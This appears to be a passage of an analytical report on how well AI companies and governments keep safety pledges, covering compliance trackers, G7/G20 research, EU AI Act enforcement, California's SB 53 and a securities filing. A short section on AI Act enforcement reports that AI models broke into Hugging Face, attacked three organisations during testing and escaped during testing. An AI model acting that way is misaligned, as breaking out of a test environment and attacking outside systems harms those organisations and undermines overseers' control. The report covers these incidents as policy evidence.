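| Wang and colleagues | Whether 16 companies carried out the White House commitments | Companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 | 13% to 83% | 80% |
| Stelling and colleagues | What 12 safety frameworks commit companies to | The text of the frameworks | 8% to 34% | 34% |
| The Midas Project | Whether 16 companies met the Seoul pledge, and how well | Published policies in February 2025 | F to B− | B− |
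| Future of Life Institute | The safety practices of nine companies in general | Publications, news reports, benchmarks and a survey, up to June 2026 | F to C+ | C+ |

Anthropic comes first in three of these four trackers and a close second in the other. This ranking may well be right, but the trackers aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate assessments would be. The Future of Life Institute built its section on safety frameworks from SaferAI's criteria and evidence, and took some of its data on safety research from AI Lab Watch. All four trackers also favour companies that write a lot down.

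The levels of the trackers' scores can't be compared. A journalist could truthfully report that Anthropic keeps 80% of its commitments or that its safety framework scores 34%, and a reader who saw only one figure would misjudge the other.

### Four verdicts on protecting model weights

Trackers can differ widely on a single subject, such as the promise to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had publicly described a secure environment for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and Google and Amazon each earned one. Meta earned none, but it was giving away the weights of its flagship models at the time, so the question mattered only for its unreleased models.

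Stein-Perlman asked whether companies were preparing to protect their weights, by the time AI greatly accelerates research, even from top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Google DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic 3%, and the other five companies, including OpenAI, zero. OpenAI therefore went from joint first to joint last, and Google overtook Anthropic. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's security got much worse in the few months between the two assessments. It had publicly described ordinary precautions, which satisfied the White House's wording but fell far short of Stein-Perlman's standard.

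Stelling and colleagues would give credit for a framework that specifies in advance which security measures the company will have in place once its models become dangerous. A company could score well on this before building any of those measures. The Future of Life Institute doesn't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

Someone checking whether OpenAI kept its promise to protect its model weights can find a score of 67%, a score of 0%, a grade for the wording of its plans, and an explanation of why no grade is possible. The 67% comes closest to answering the question because it is the only one of the four based on what OpenAI promised. But it relies on OpenAI's own description of its security, and the institute's refusal to give a score is arguably the most honest response.

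### The case for and against scoring on disclosure

The main advantage of scoring companies on what they publish is that anyone can check the result. Wang and colleagues released a justification for each of their 480 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to a document the researchers missed. A company that has kept a promise but still gets a zero can easily fix this by publishing the evidence. Anthropic already lists its commitments on a web page, next to the actions it has taken on each. Some openness seems possible even on security, because for each of the three items on model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

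Companies also rate themselves too generously when nobody checks. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies, but it cited material it had released to everybody, which Wang and colleagues didn't count towards that promise. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce no points for it.

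The case for marking companies down for publishing nothing is stronger under the Seoul pledge than under the White House commitments. The Seoul signatories agreed to be publicly transparent about how they were implementing the pledge, as Freshfields notes, so a company that publishes nothing has already broken part of it. The White House signatories made no such general promise, so marking them down holds them to a standard they never accepted, even if it's a reasonable one.

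What a company publishes, however, can differ from what it does. A company with a large communications department can document everything, while a smaller one may run the same tests and write nothing up. Trackers that rely on disclosure also can't detect when a company misdescribes what it does. Wang and colleagues treated all companies alike by excluding news reports and leaks, but those are the sources most likely to reveal a broken promise. Their scoring rule also rewarded constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. For example, they credited Meta with protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although they knew that the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

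The worst problem for anyone testing leading indicators is that a company's openness can affect both the indicator and the tracker's score. Suppose 100 companies promised to test their models and half of them do. Each half has 25 open companies and 25 secretive ones. A tracker finds evidence of testing at all 25 open companies that test but at only 5 of the secretive ones that do, so it marks 30 promises as kept and 70 as not kept. Now suppose 80% of open companies and 20% of secretive ones have a web page about their safety team, whether or not they test. The page reflects only openness, so its true likelihood ratio as an indicator of testing is 1. But it appears at 21 of the 30 companies marked as keeping their promise (70%) and at 29 of the other 70 (41%), which gives a ratio of 1.7. An observer relying on the tracker would wrongly conclude that safety web pages predict testing.

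Researchers can avoid this problem by taking the record of results from someone other than the company, such as an outside tester, or by studying only promises whose fulfilment is public by nature, such as publishing a framework by a certain date. Marking the zeros as unknown would be more honest than counting them as failures, but it wouldn't make the test work. On model weights, it would leave only the five companies that earned at least one point, and nobody could calculate a likelihood ratio without known failures to compare them with.

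## What the wording and setting of a pledge predict

AI companies' promises are too few and too recent to show which kinds they tend to keep, but governments have a much longer record. Since 1996, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has picked out priority commitments from each summit of the G7, which comprises seven rich democracies and the European Union, and scored every member on how well it kept them. Together with a Russian academy, it does the same for the larger G20. Researchers can use these thousands of scores to study what an observer could have predicted about compliance on the day a commitment was announced.

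The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) uses public information to grade members' compliance with their commitments. Full compliance counts as 100%, partial compliance or work in progress as 50%, and failure or action against the commitment as 0%. A member that has started work on every commitment but completed none therefore averages 50%.

### What went with compliance

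Rapson and Kirton, in *AI for Global Governance*, analysed 5,994 assessments of G7 members and 7,940 of G20 members, each scoring one member on one commitment. Members fully met 62% of commitments in the G7 and 54% in the G20. The results are presented as percentage effects on the probability of compliance, but these must be changes in the odds, because the +110% effect for G20 commitments on macroeconomic policy would raise a probability of 54% above 100%. The table converts the effects into probabilities, using 62% and 54% as the starting points. A dash means the study gives no figure.

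| Feature | G7: change in odds | G7: chance, from 62% | G20: change in odds | G20: chance, from 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers met before the summit | +30% | 68% | +55% | 65% |
| Ministers met after the summit | – | – | +49% | 64% |
| The member hosted the summit | +19% | 66% | +46% | 63% |
| An official body worked on the subject | +22% | 67% | – | – |
| More binding language | – | – | +37% | 62% |
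| Multi-year timeframe | – | – | −37% | 43% |
| Specific date | – | – | −40% | 41% |
| Sum of money | – | – | −55% | 35% |

The conversions are rough, because an average commitment already has some of these features, but they show that most of the effects are modest. For example, learning that ministers had met before a G20 summit would raise an observer's estimate of the probability of compliance from slightly over one-half to about two-thirds.

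Rapson and Kirton think ministerial meetings and binding language are the features most likely to cause compliance. Meetings let governments exchange information and coordinate, and strong wording may create a sense of urgency. Causation could also run the other way, if leaders convene ministers and accept strong wording on subjects their governments are already working on. The direction matters little for forecasting, but it matters a lot to a campaigner who hopes to make governments act by getting "should" changed to "will".

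Some other results suggest caution. In the G7, mentioning democracy or human rights raised the odds of compliance by 105%, more than any meeting did, and the reason is unclear. Commitments on international cooperation had 138% higher odds of compliance in the G7 but 40% lower odds in the G20. Digital commitments, the category that includes AI, had higher odds in both groups, by 130% in the G7 and 19% in the G20. Effects that differ this much between two overlapping groups of governments may not carry over to AI companies, which don't have ministers or host summits.

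### Why precise promises score worse

The results for dates and money look counterintuitive. By the logic of tied hands, a government's promise should be more credible if it names a sum and a deadline, because anyone can then embarrass the government for missing them.

One explanation is that a precise promise is easier to fail. Suppose two governments each spend $40 million on testing AI models. One had promised to spend $50 million by December, and the other had promised to "support" testing. The first has partly failed and the second has fully complied, though both spent the same amount.

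A feature of a pledge can predict both low compliance scores and more real work. In another invented example, governments make 50 precise pledges and 50 vague ones. They do substantial work on 30 of the precise pledges (60%) but complete only 20 in full and on time, so measured compliance is 40%. They do substantial work on only 15 of the vague pledges (30%), but scorers find enough activity to pass 40, so measured compliance is 80%. An observer who used these compliance scores to choose indicators would wrongly treat precision as a sign that a pledge is less likely to be acted on.

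The G7's 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, produced both vague and specific commitments. All eight members fully complied with a vague one, to promote investment in quantum technology. The lowest score, 31%, went to a more specific commitment to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, including a set of minimum criteria. No member fully complied with it, and three failed outright. But vague commitments didn't always score well, and a loose promise to support countries with debt problems got only 56%.

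Leaders also don't attach dates and sums to promises at random. They may name sums mostly when they promise aid, which is hard to deliver however they word it. Vague promises may also differ from specific ones in substance. Tørstad and Wiborg (2023), in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, found that ambiguity gives states a reason to pledge cautiously, which leads to higher compliance. They suggest that some states with ambiguous targets would promise more with less ambiguity.

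So the G20 figures are a poor argument against precise pledges. Wang and colleagues called for more precision after scoring the White House commitments. Unlike a deadline set by law, a date in a summit text has no legal force, but observers can use it to know when to check on the pledge.

### How good are the forecasts?

Together, summit characteristics, economic conditions and wording explain only 7.3% of the variation in G7 compliance and 8.3% in the G20, as measured by how much better a model with these features fits the data than one that uses only the average. Rapson and Kirton conclude that much of compliance may depend on unknown factors or chance.

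They also tested their models on cases held back from the analysis. A logistic regression, which adds up the separate effects of the features, predicted 67% of these cases correctly. A random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees, predicted 88% correctly for the G7 and 86% for the G20.

The regression's 67% accuracy means little without a baseline. If members fully met 62% of G7 commitments, always predicting success would be right 62% of the time, and the same strategy would be right 54% of the time for the G20. The study doesn't specify whether the 67% refers to the G7, where it would be five percentage points above the baseline, or to the G20, where it would be thirteen points above.

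The random forest looks far better, but its result depends on how the researchers chose the held-back cases, which they don't explain. Each G7 commitment produces about eight assessments, one per member, which tend to be similar. At Kananaskis, all eight members fully complied with four of the 20 assessed commitments. If the researchers held back individual assessments at random, the forest's training data usually included other members' results on the same commitment. The forest could then score well by identifying easy commitments from their combination of features, which wouldn't help it predict compliance with a new commitment.

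A fairer test would train the model only on earlier summits, test it on later ones, and compare it with a simple rule based on each member's past record. That rule might be hard to beat, since at Kananaskis the European Union averaged 95% and Japan 65%. Rapson and Kirton did publish real forecasts for the G20's 2023 summit in New Delhi, listing the 20 commitments most at risk. Only three of the 20 include a year, and eight are about trade, mostly in very general terms. The model's lowest forecasts therefore seem to depend more on a commitment's subject than on precise wording.

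### A 92% record on AI

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, calculated that members' compliance with the G7's AI commitments averaged 92%, compared with 78% for its commitments on all subjects since the summits began. He concluded that governments "do back home" what their leaders promise together.

The 92% average covers four of the 57 commitments that leaders made on AI between 2018 and 2024. It leaves out three others for which the research group has also published scores.

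| Summit | What leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote retraining for new jobs, including for women and underrepresented groups | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Keep exploring ways to share AI research and best practices | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Aim to rally partners around an open and human-centric approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Have ministers set up a process for discussing generative AI by the end of the year | 100% |
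| Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |

Average compliance across all seven is still 91%. But none of these commitments required a government to test a dangerous model or to stop a company from releasing one, so the average is almost no evidence of whether governments keep promises of that kind. The comparison with 78% is also misleading, because compliance with all commitments has been higher in recent years. Compliance with the AI commitments since 2021 was two to eight percentage points above the average for their own summits.

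The 2024 commitment was easy to comply with. Under the scoring rules in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025), a member needed four "strong actions" in almost a year. These included funding research on how AI will change work, working with universities to prepare the future workforce, and setting up retraining schemes. Attending meetings counted as a weak action. Seven of the eight members got full marks, and France got half. A large rich country would probably do four such things in a year even if its leaders had not attended the summit.

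### Easy pieces

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this objection to a field of research in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Other scholars in the field had observed that states mostly comply with treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little. They blamed most failures to comply on ambiguous texts, lack of capacity and events outside a government's control, and recommended help and openness instead of sanctions.

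Downs and colleagues compared this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after a 75% cut in rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the orchestras switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to sign, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

She needed a measure of difficulty. Downs and colleagues proposed one for treaties, the *depth of cooperation*, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each gains by cheating on a deal to cut them. A cut of 5% holds if each side answers cheating with two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.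 If cheating goes unpunished, we should therefore expect states to sign shallow treaties and comply with them very well.

Several famous treaties fit this pattern. The 1972 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based missile launchers at existing levels. Their 1979 agreement allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Countries made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before ratifying the Montreal Protocol. In world trade, by contrast, countries made deeper commitments as penalties grew stronger.

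The argument has weak points. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is crude, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. One apparent counterexample is the treaty that cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40% without any provision for enforcement. They answer that the Soviet system changed so much that the cuts may not have been a real sacrifice. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute. They also accept that new technology, prices and ideas can produce deep cooperation without much punishment.

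In *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) asked policy and scientific experts to rate countries' climate pledges. The countries with the boldest pledges also had the most credible ones, which challenges the idea that easy promises are the ones governments keep. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in credibility than any other factor studied. These ratings reflect what experts expect, and the experts may simply trust well-run European governments. *The Ambition Trap* (2025) warns that very ambitious climate pledges could still lead to widespread failure.

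Both views could be right. Capable governments may promise more and deliver more, while each government still struggles most with its most demanding promises. Whatever the truth about enforcement, high compliance scores may reflect easy promises. Before treating 92% as a base rate for AI safety pledges, an observer needs to know how many of the scored promises were as demanding as the new one.

One of their cases is encouraging for people who write AI pledges. Until 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which are expensive and reduce cargo space, and compliance was almost perfect. Port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Owners obeyed the new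 rule even though it was precise and costly, partly because a missing tank is much easier to find than an illegal discharge in mid-ocean.

### Who stood behind the promise

The signature on a pledge can be as informative as its text. In 2019 the members of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, committed in a public statement to lead their companies for the benefit of all stakeholders, including workers and customers as well as shareholders. Newspapers treated this as a historic change, and according to Fortune (2021), Reuters called it "a bombshell".

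Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, found that the companies' boards generally hadn't approved the pledge. A board normally decides on major changes of direction, so the most plausible explanation, they argue in *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020), is that the chief executives didn't think they were committing to one. Some may have believed that their companies already treated stakeholders well enough. Even then, the pledge had no depth, because signing it changed nothing. The companies' public, board-approved governance guidelines also suggested that no major change was intended.

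However, board approval is far from a guarantee that a company will follow through. Boards had approved all the share buyback plans that Westphal and Zajac studied, yet companies left more than half of the announced shares unbought. Deliberately announcing a larger buyback than the company expects to make is illegal, according to Baker, Veit and Powell in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, but the likely rise in the share price gives companies a reason to do it. Approval is therefore only a mildly good sign, though its absence is a fairly bad one for a pledge that claims to change how a company works.

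A company's past conduct is also a weaker predictor than one might expect. Many of the 412 companies in the buyback study had earlier adopted plans meant to tie executives' pay to long-term results, and 54% of such plans never led to any grant of shares. Companies that had granted nothing under their pay plans later bought back slightly less of their available shares each year than companies that had granted everything, a difference of about one percentage point against an average of 9%. A company's record on previous buybacks was an even weaker predictor, and in most of the models its direct effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

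When a company signs may also matter. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994), an earlier study of those pay plans, found that early adopters were more likely to intend to carry them out, while later adopters may have been seeking legitimacy. An AI company that joins a pledge after all its competitors have signed could also be seeking legitimacy. The White House commitments can't show whether timing matters, because the later signatories were also in different lines of business from the earlier ones.

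### Reading an AI pledge on day one

A pledge's verbs are the easiest thing to check. In the 2025 AI statement from Kananaskis, leaders repeatedly "intend to", "plan to" or "look to" do things, and at one point they "expect to encourage a focus in our initiatives", which a government could hardly fail to do. Subject matter is almost as easy to check. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments from 2018 dealt with risks, but only 8 of the 47 in the 2025 statement did, so a high compliance score for the later set would mostly concern AI adoption.

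An observer should pay attention to what is due under a pledge as well as when. The Kananaskis leaders precisely defined one task, telling their ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year. The ministers delivered it in October, and it consisted of 21 further commitments. The research group didn't score this promise, but it gave 100% to the 2023 promise of a discussion process, which also had a deadline. Deadlines seem to do little harm when the task is to produce a document or hold a meeting.

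Judging a pledge's depth takes some research, because the text rarely describes what the signatory already does. For example, an AI company might announce that it will give outside testers four weeks with every flagship model before release and publish their findings on launch day. If testers used to get one week, the company has promised three more, but if they already got four, only the publication is new. The company's previous model reports may show what it did before, and a journalist can ask about this on the day of the announcement. She can also ask whether the board approved the policy and who can make exceptions.

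Suppose a competitor announces only that it is "committed to rigorous testing". An observer should estimate two probabilities for each company: that a tracker will eventually mark the promise as kept, and that the company will do something it wouldn't have done otherwise. For the competitor, reasonable guesses might be 85% and 10%. For the company with the four-week rule, they might be 60% and 45%, since one rushed launch would break the promise even if testers got more time with every other model. Writing down both estimates helps the observer avoid assuming that a promise likely to be marked as kept is also likely to change the company's behaviour.

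## Legal steps: binding duties, designated authorities and notifications

A government often has to change the law to carry out a promise, and the legal steps tend to come in the same order. The legislature creates a duty, the government names an authority to enforce it, officials formally notify whoever is entitled to know, and eventually the authority uses its powers against someone.

A statute shows that a majority once supported the promise, and makes it harder to drop because repeal takes another majority. Naming an authority establishes who is responsible for the promise, and so who is to blame if it isn't kept. A notification shows little except that it was sent. The first use of a power is the best evidence of the four because it is part of the promised action, but it may come years after the statute.

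### Who enforces the AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. According to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning products built with AI, such as software that ranks job applicants.

Article 70 gave each of the 27 member states until 2 August 2025 to name at least one *market surveillance authority* and one *notifying authority*. The market surveillance authority checks products already on sale and can fine their makers. The notifying authority approves the independent bodies that inspect certain high-risk products before sale. A state with several market surveillance authorities must name one as its single point of contact.

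Compliance with Article 70 is only indirect evidence about the most capable models, because the AI Office oversees those. Article 70 is still a good case for studying this indicator because it gives 27 governments the same AI duty and the same deadline, which is rare.

Seven states had told the Commission who their authority was by early September 2025, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). The board of national representatives that monitors the Act postponed a meeting because most states were late. Marcelin counted eight contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. In June, the Future of Life Institute's own list showed nine states with both authorities, 12 with only one of the two, a proposal or an announcement, and six with neither. In September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), the latest count, catalogued 72 bodies in the EU, Iceland,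 Liechtenstein and Norway.

| Date | Source | Unit of the count | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2025 | ECO News | States with an authority on the Commission's list | 7 |
| March 2026 | Marcelin | Contact points on the Commission's list | 8 |
| 17 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | States that have named both authorities | 9 |
| 1 September 2026 | Cabas Arráiz | Bodies with a role under the Act, in 30 countries | 72 |

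Lining up the first three numbers gives a false impression of slow but steady progress. The undated list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also has eight entries, the original seven states plus Italy. Only five of those eight are among the institute's nine. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta had named both authorities but were not on the Commission's list, while Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain were on it but had not named both.

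The Commission's list can be behind or ahead of national law, so a notification is a poor substitute for reading the law itself. The list marks Slovenia's choice as awaiting final adoption, though the institute reports that the Slovenian law took effect in November 2025. Cabas Arráiz attributes such gaps to administrative lag. The list also shows Latvia's consumer protection agency without marking it as pending, but the institute found only a ministry report suggesting that agency.

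The count of 72 bodies is the newest figure, but it doesn't show how many states have complied. Cabas Arráiz lists Austria, Belgium and Estonia among the countries with a centralised model, although the institute found in June that none of the three had appointed an authority. He may be counting bodies that are expected to be appointed. The best recent figure for Article 70 itself is nine of 27 states, and it has probably risen a little since. Poland's lower house passed its bill six days before the institute's last update.

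Even a state with both authorities can lack someone to enforce a particular rule. Denmark was one of the nine because its law took effect on the deadline. But when the Act's transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, the responsible ministry said it was still working out who would supervise them. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) explains that the government had introduced a bill, but it lapsed at the March election. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council pointed out that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

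By contrast, all 27 states have identified the authorities that protect fundamental rights, as the Act also required. These bodies already had that job, and the Act mainly gives them the right to see documents. Identifying them required no new regulator and little debate, so full compliance here is about as weak an indicator of follow-through as a full score on an easy G7 commitment.

### What a missed deadline means

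Twenty of 27 states missed the deadline, but this isn't strong evidence that they oppose the AI Act or will ignore it. EU governments often miss deadlines, even for ordinary energy law. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against 18 states, two-thirds of the total, over a single set of electricity rules. The Commission can do the same to states that haven't named an AI authority.

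*Complying with Europe* (Falkner, Treib, Hartlapp and Leiber, 2005) followed six EU labour directives, on subjects such as working time and parental leave, through the 15 states that were then members. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own law, or *transpose*. Long delays after the deadline were common, and no single cause explained them, so the book sorted countries into three groups by how they usually handled directives. *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (Falkner and Treib, 2008) added a fourth group after looking at four of the newer members.

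The groups allow a rough check of whether naming an AI authority predicts later enforcement. The table compares them with the Future of Life Institute's count, excluding the United Kingdom because it has left the EU.

| Group | Typical habit | States | Both AI authorities named by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law observance | Governments transpose EU law and apply it | Denmark, Finland, Sweden | 2 of 3 |
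| Domestic politics | Transposition depends on whether it suits the parties in power | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Netherlands, Spain | 0 of 5 |
| Transposition neglect | Officials often do little until the Commission intervenes | France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal | 0 of 4 |
| Dead letters | Parliament may pass the law, but people and authorities don't follow it | Czech Republic, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia | 4 of 6 |

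On these numbers, naming both authorities doesn't help distinguish countries where laws usually work from countries where they usually stay on paper, since those two groups have the best records. The check is crude because the groups are tiny, the classification comes from labour law, and countries can change in two decades. The early designations by Ireland and Italy are not much reason to expect vigorous enforcement of the AI Act there, though both countries may well enforce it vigorously.

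*Decoupling practical and legal compliance* (Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama, 2016) calls this pattern "decoupling", the term used earlier for companies. It compares states' legal transposition of EU directives with their practice and treats the two as separate achievements. The distinction is easy to lose in official figures because the European Commission can simply count notifications, but to check practice it has to find out what inspectors do in 27 countries.

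These studies apply to the AI Act better than most evidence in this field, because the governments, and often the ministries, are the same. The AI Act differs in being a regulation, which binds companies directly. A slow government can therefore delay enforcement but not the duty itself, so a Danish firm must label its deepfakes even while nobody in Denmark checks.

### When legislators move the date

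A legislature can also postpone the duty. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

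According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the proposal tied the delay to the readiness of technical standards and of the bodies that assess products. States approve those bodies through notifying authorities, which many states had failed to name. That failure plausibly helped to justify postponing the next legal step. A missing notifying authority is also a weaker warning sign now, because the delay leaves the authority with less to do.

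A government with enough votes can amend a statute that binds it. The best warning that the August 2026 date would be postponed was the omnibus proposal nine months earlier. An observer who only waited for the date would have missed it. However, the omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on schedule.

### The first use of powers

General-purpose models make a cleaner test of enforcement because providers of new models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't punish them until 2 August 2026. In March 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an AI Office official's complaint that the largest companies hesitated to share information, including the summary of their training data that the Act requires.

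The Commission can now demand documents, get access to models and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It used the mildest of these powers within about three weeks of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

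Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that hadn't published the summary of their training data. If many of the missing summaries now appear, that will be decent evidence that the power got companies to comply when the duty alone had not.

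Sending a company a letter requesting information takes the Commission little effort. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not responding. Evaluating a model takes experts, and a large fine probably means years in court. Each further step is stronger evidence of serious enforcement, because a regulator that only wanted to appear active would stop at the letters.

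Events have already put pressure on the Commission to go further. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. In September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned recalling models as a last resort (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission questioned both companies in October and sent more questions in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices.

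The spokesman's remark is almost useless as a signal. The November questions are a better one, because follow-up questions suggest that somebody is working on the case, and formal proceedings would be better still. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. On 6 December, however, the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

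The Act may not cover what happened, because it exempts research and the models escaped during testing, a problem raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc's article mentions a possible way around this: treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission never fines anyone, an observer will have to work out whether it lacked the will, the legal basis or enough staff (the AI Office has only about 40 people working on AI safety).

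Reporting duties have the same ambiguity. Providers must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The article adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Until the Commission or a court settles the reporting threshold, a missing report is weak evidence of a breach.

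### Deadlines in an executive order

Legal deadlines can fail even when one president controls all the agencies involved. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It was not a safety commitment, and if anything it threatened some, but it shows how much a date in a legal instrument is worth. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported in April 2026 that three tasks due on 11 March had produced nothing public:

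- The Federal Trade Commission had not issued guidance on how consumer protection law applies to AI models.
- The Commerce Department had not published its list of "onerous" state laws.
- The Commerce Department had not set rules tying broadband money to states' AI laws.

A delay in one step also delays the steps that depend on it. For example, the Federal Communications Commission has to consider a national reporting standard, but not until 90 days after officials have identified the conflicting state laws.

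One major part of the order did appear, a four-page recommendation to Congress for a single federal policy. It was closer to a list of priorities than to a plan, and it bound nobody. The G7 record suggested that governments usually meet deadlines for producing documents. These cases suggest that they are less likely to do so when a document would have consequences for somebody, as the missing guidance and list of laws would have. Axios notes that those also needed to stand up in court.

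An executive order is also less binding than a statute, because the next president can revoke it and such orders routinely state that they create no rights enforceable in court. However, the Federal Trade Commission said at the time that its statement would come out very soon, and a month's delay on hard legal work does not prove abandonment.

### Duties on companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of AI companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within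 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Before 2026, companies could choose whether to publish a safety framework, so publishing one was some evidence of care. The law now requires every covered company to publish one, so having a framework no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones. A company's statements about following its framework have become more informative, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements on that subject, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

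However, California's attorney general can seek only up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. The company in the earlier example saved $12 million by skipping its tests, so a single fine wouldn't deter it even if the state were certain to find out. Under the AI Act, a hypothetical company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, and a 2% chance of that would cancel the saving. SB 53 probably works mainly through embarrassment and its protection for whistleblowers. The first public accusation of a violation, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, came within weeks of the law taking effect, and OpenAI disputes it.

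SB 53 also requires a company to follow only the current version of its framework. A company can weaken an inconvenient promise, publish a justification and comply fully with the weaker version. Anyone using legal compliance as an indicator therefore needs to keep old versions of the framework to see whether its promises have been weakened.

The AI Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 computing operations, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such models pose systemic risks and gives their providers heavier duties, including testing and incident reports. A provider can argue that its model is an exception.

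A company that notifies the Commission accepts that the duties apply to it, but it may not have carried them out. A missing notification is more informative, because failing to report a model that clearly exceeded the threshold would be a bad sign about the rest of a provider's compliance. Outside researchers can in principle check for this, since they can often estimate roughly how much computing a model needed and the Commission has to publish a list of models above the threshold.

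### Statements that carry liability

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, and a false claim there carries more legal risk than one in a blog post. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated properly, so they have their own reason to check each sentence.

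In its amended filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The admission is fairly credible because it is unwelcome news for a company about to sell shares, and a false account could bring lawsuits. It doesn't show that Anthropic has taken the precautions its policy attaches to the threshold.

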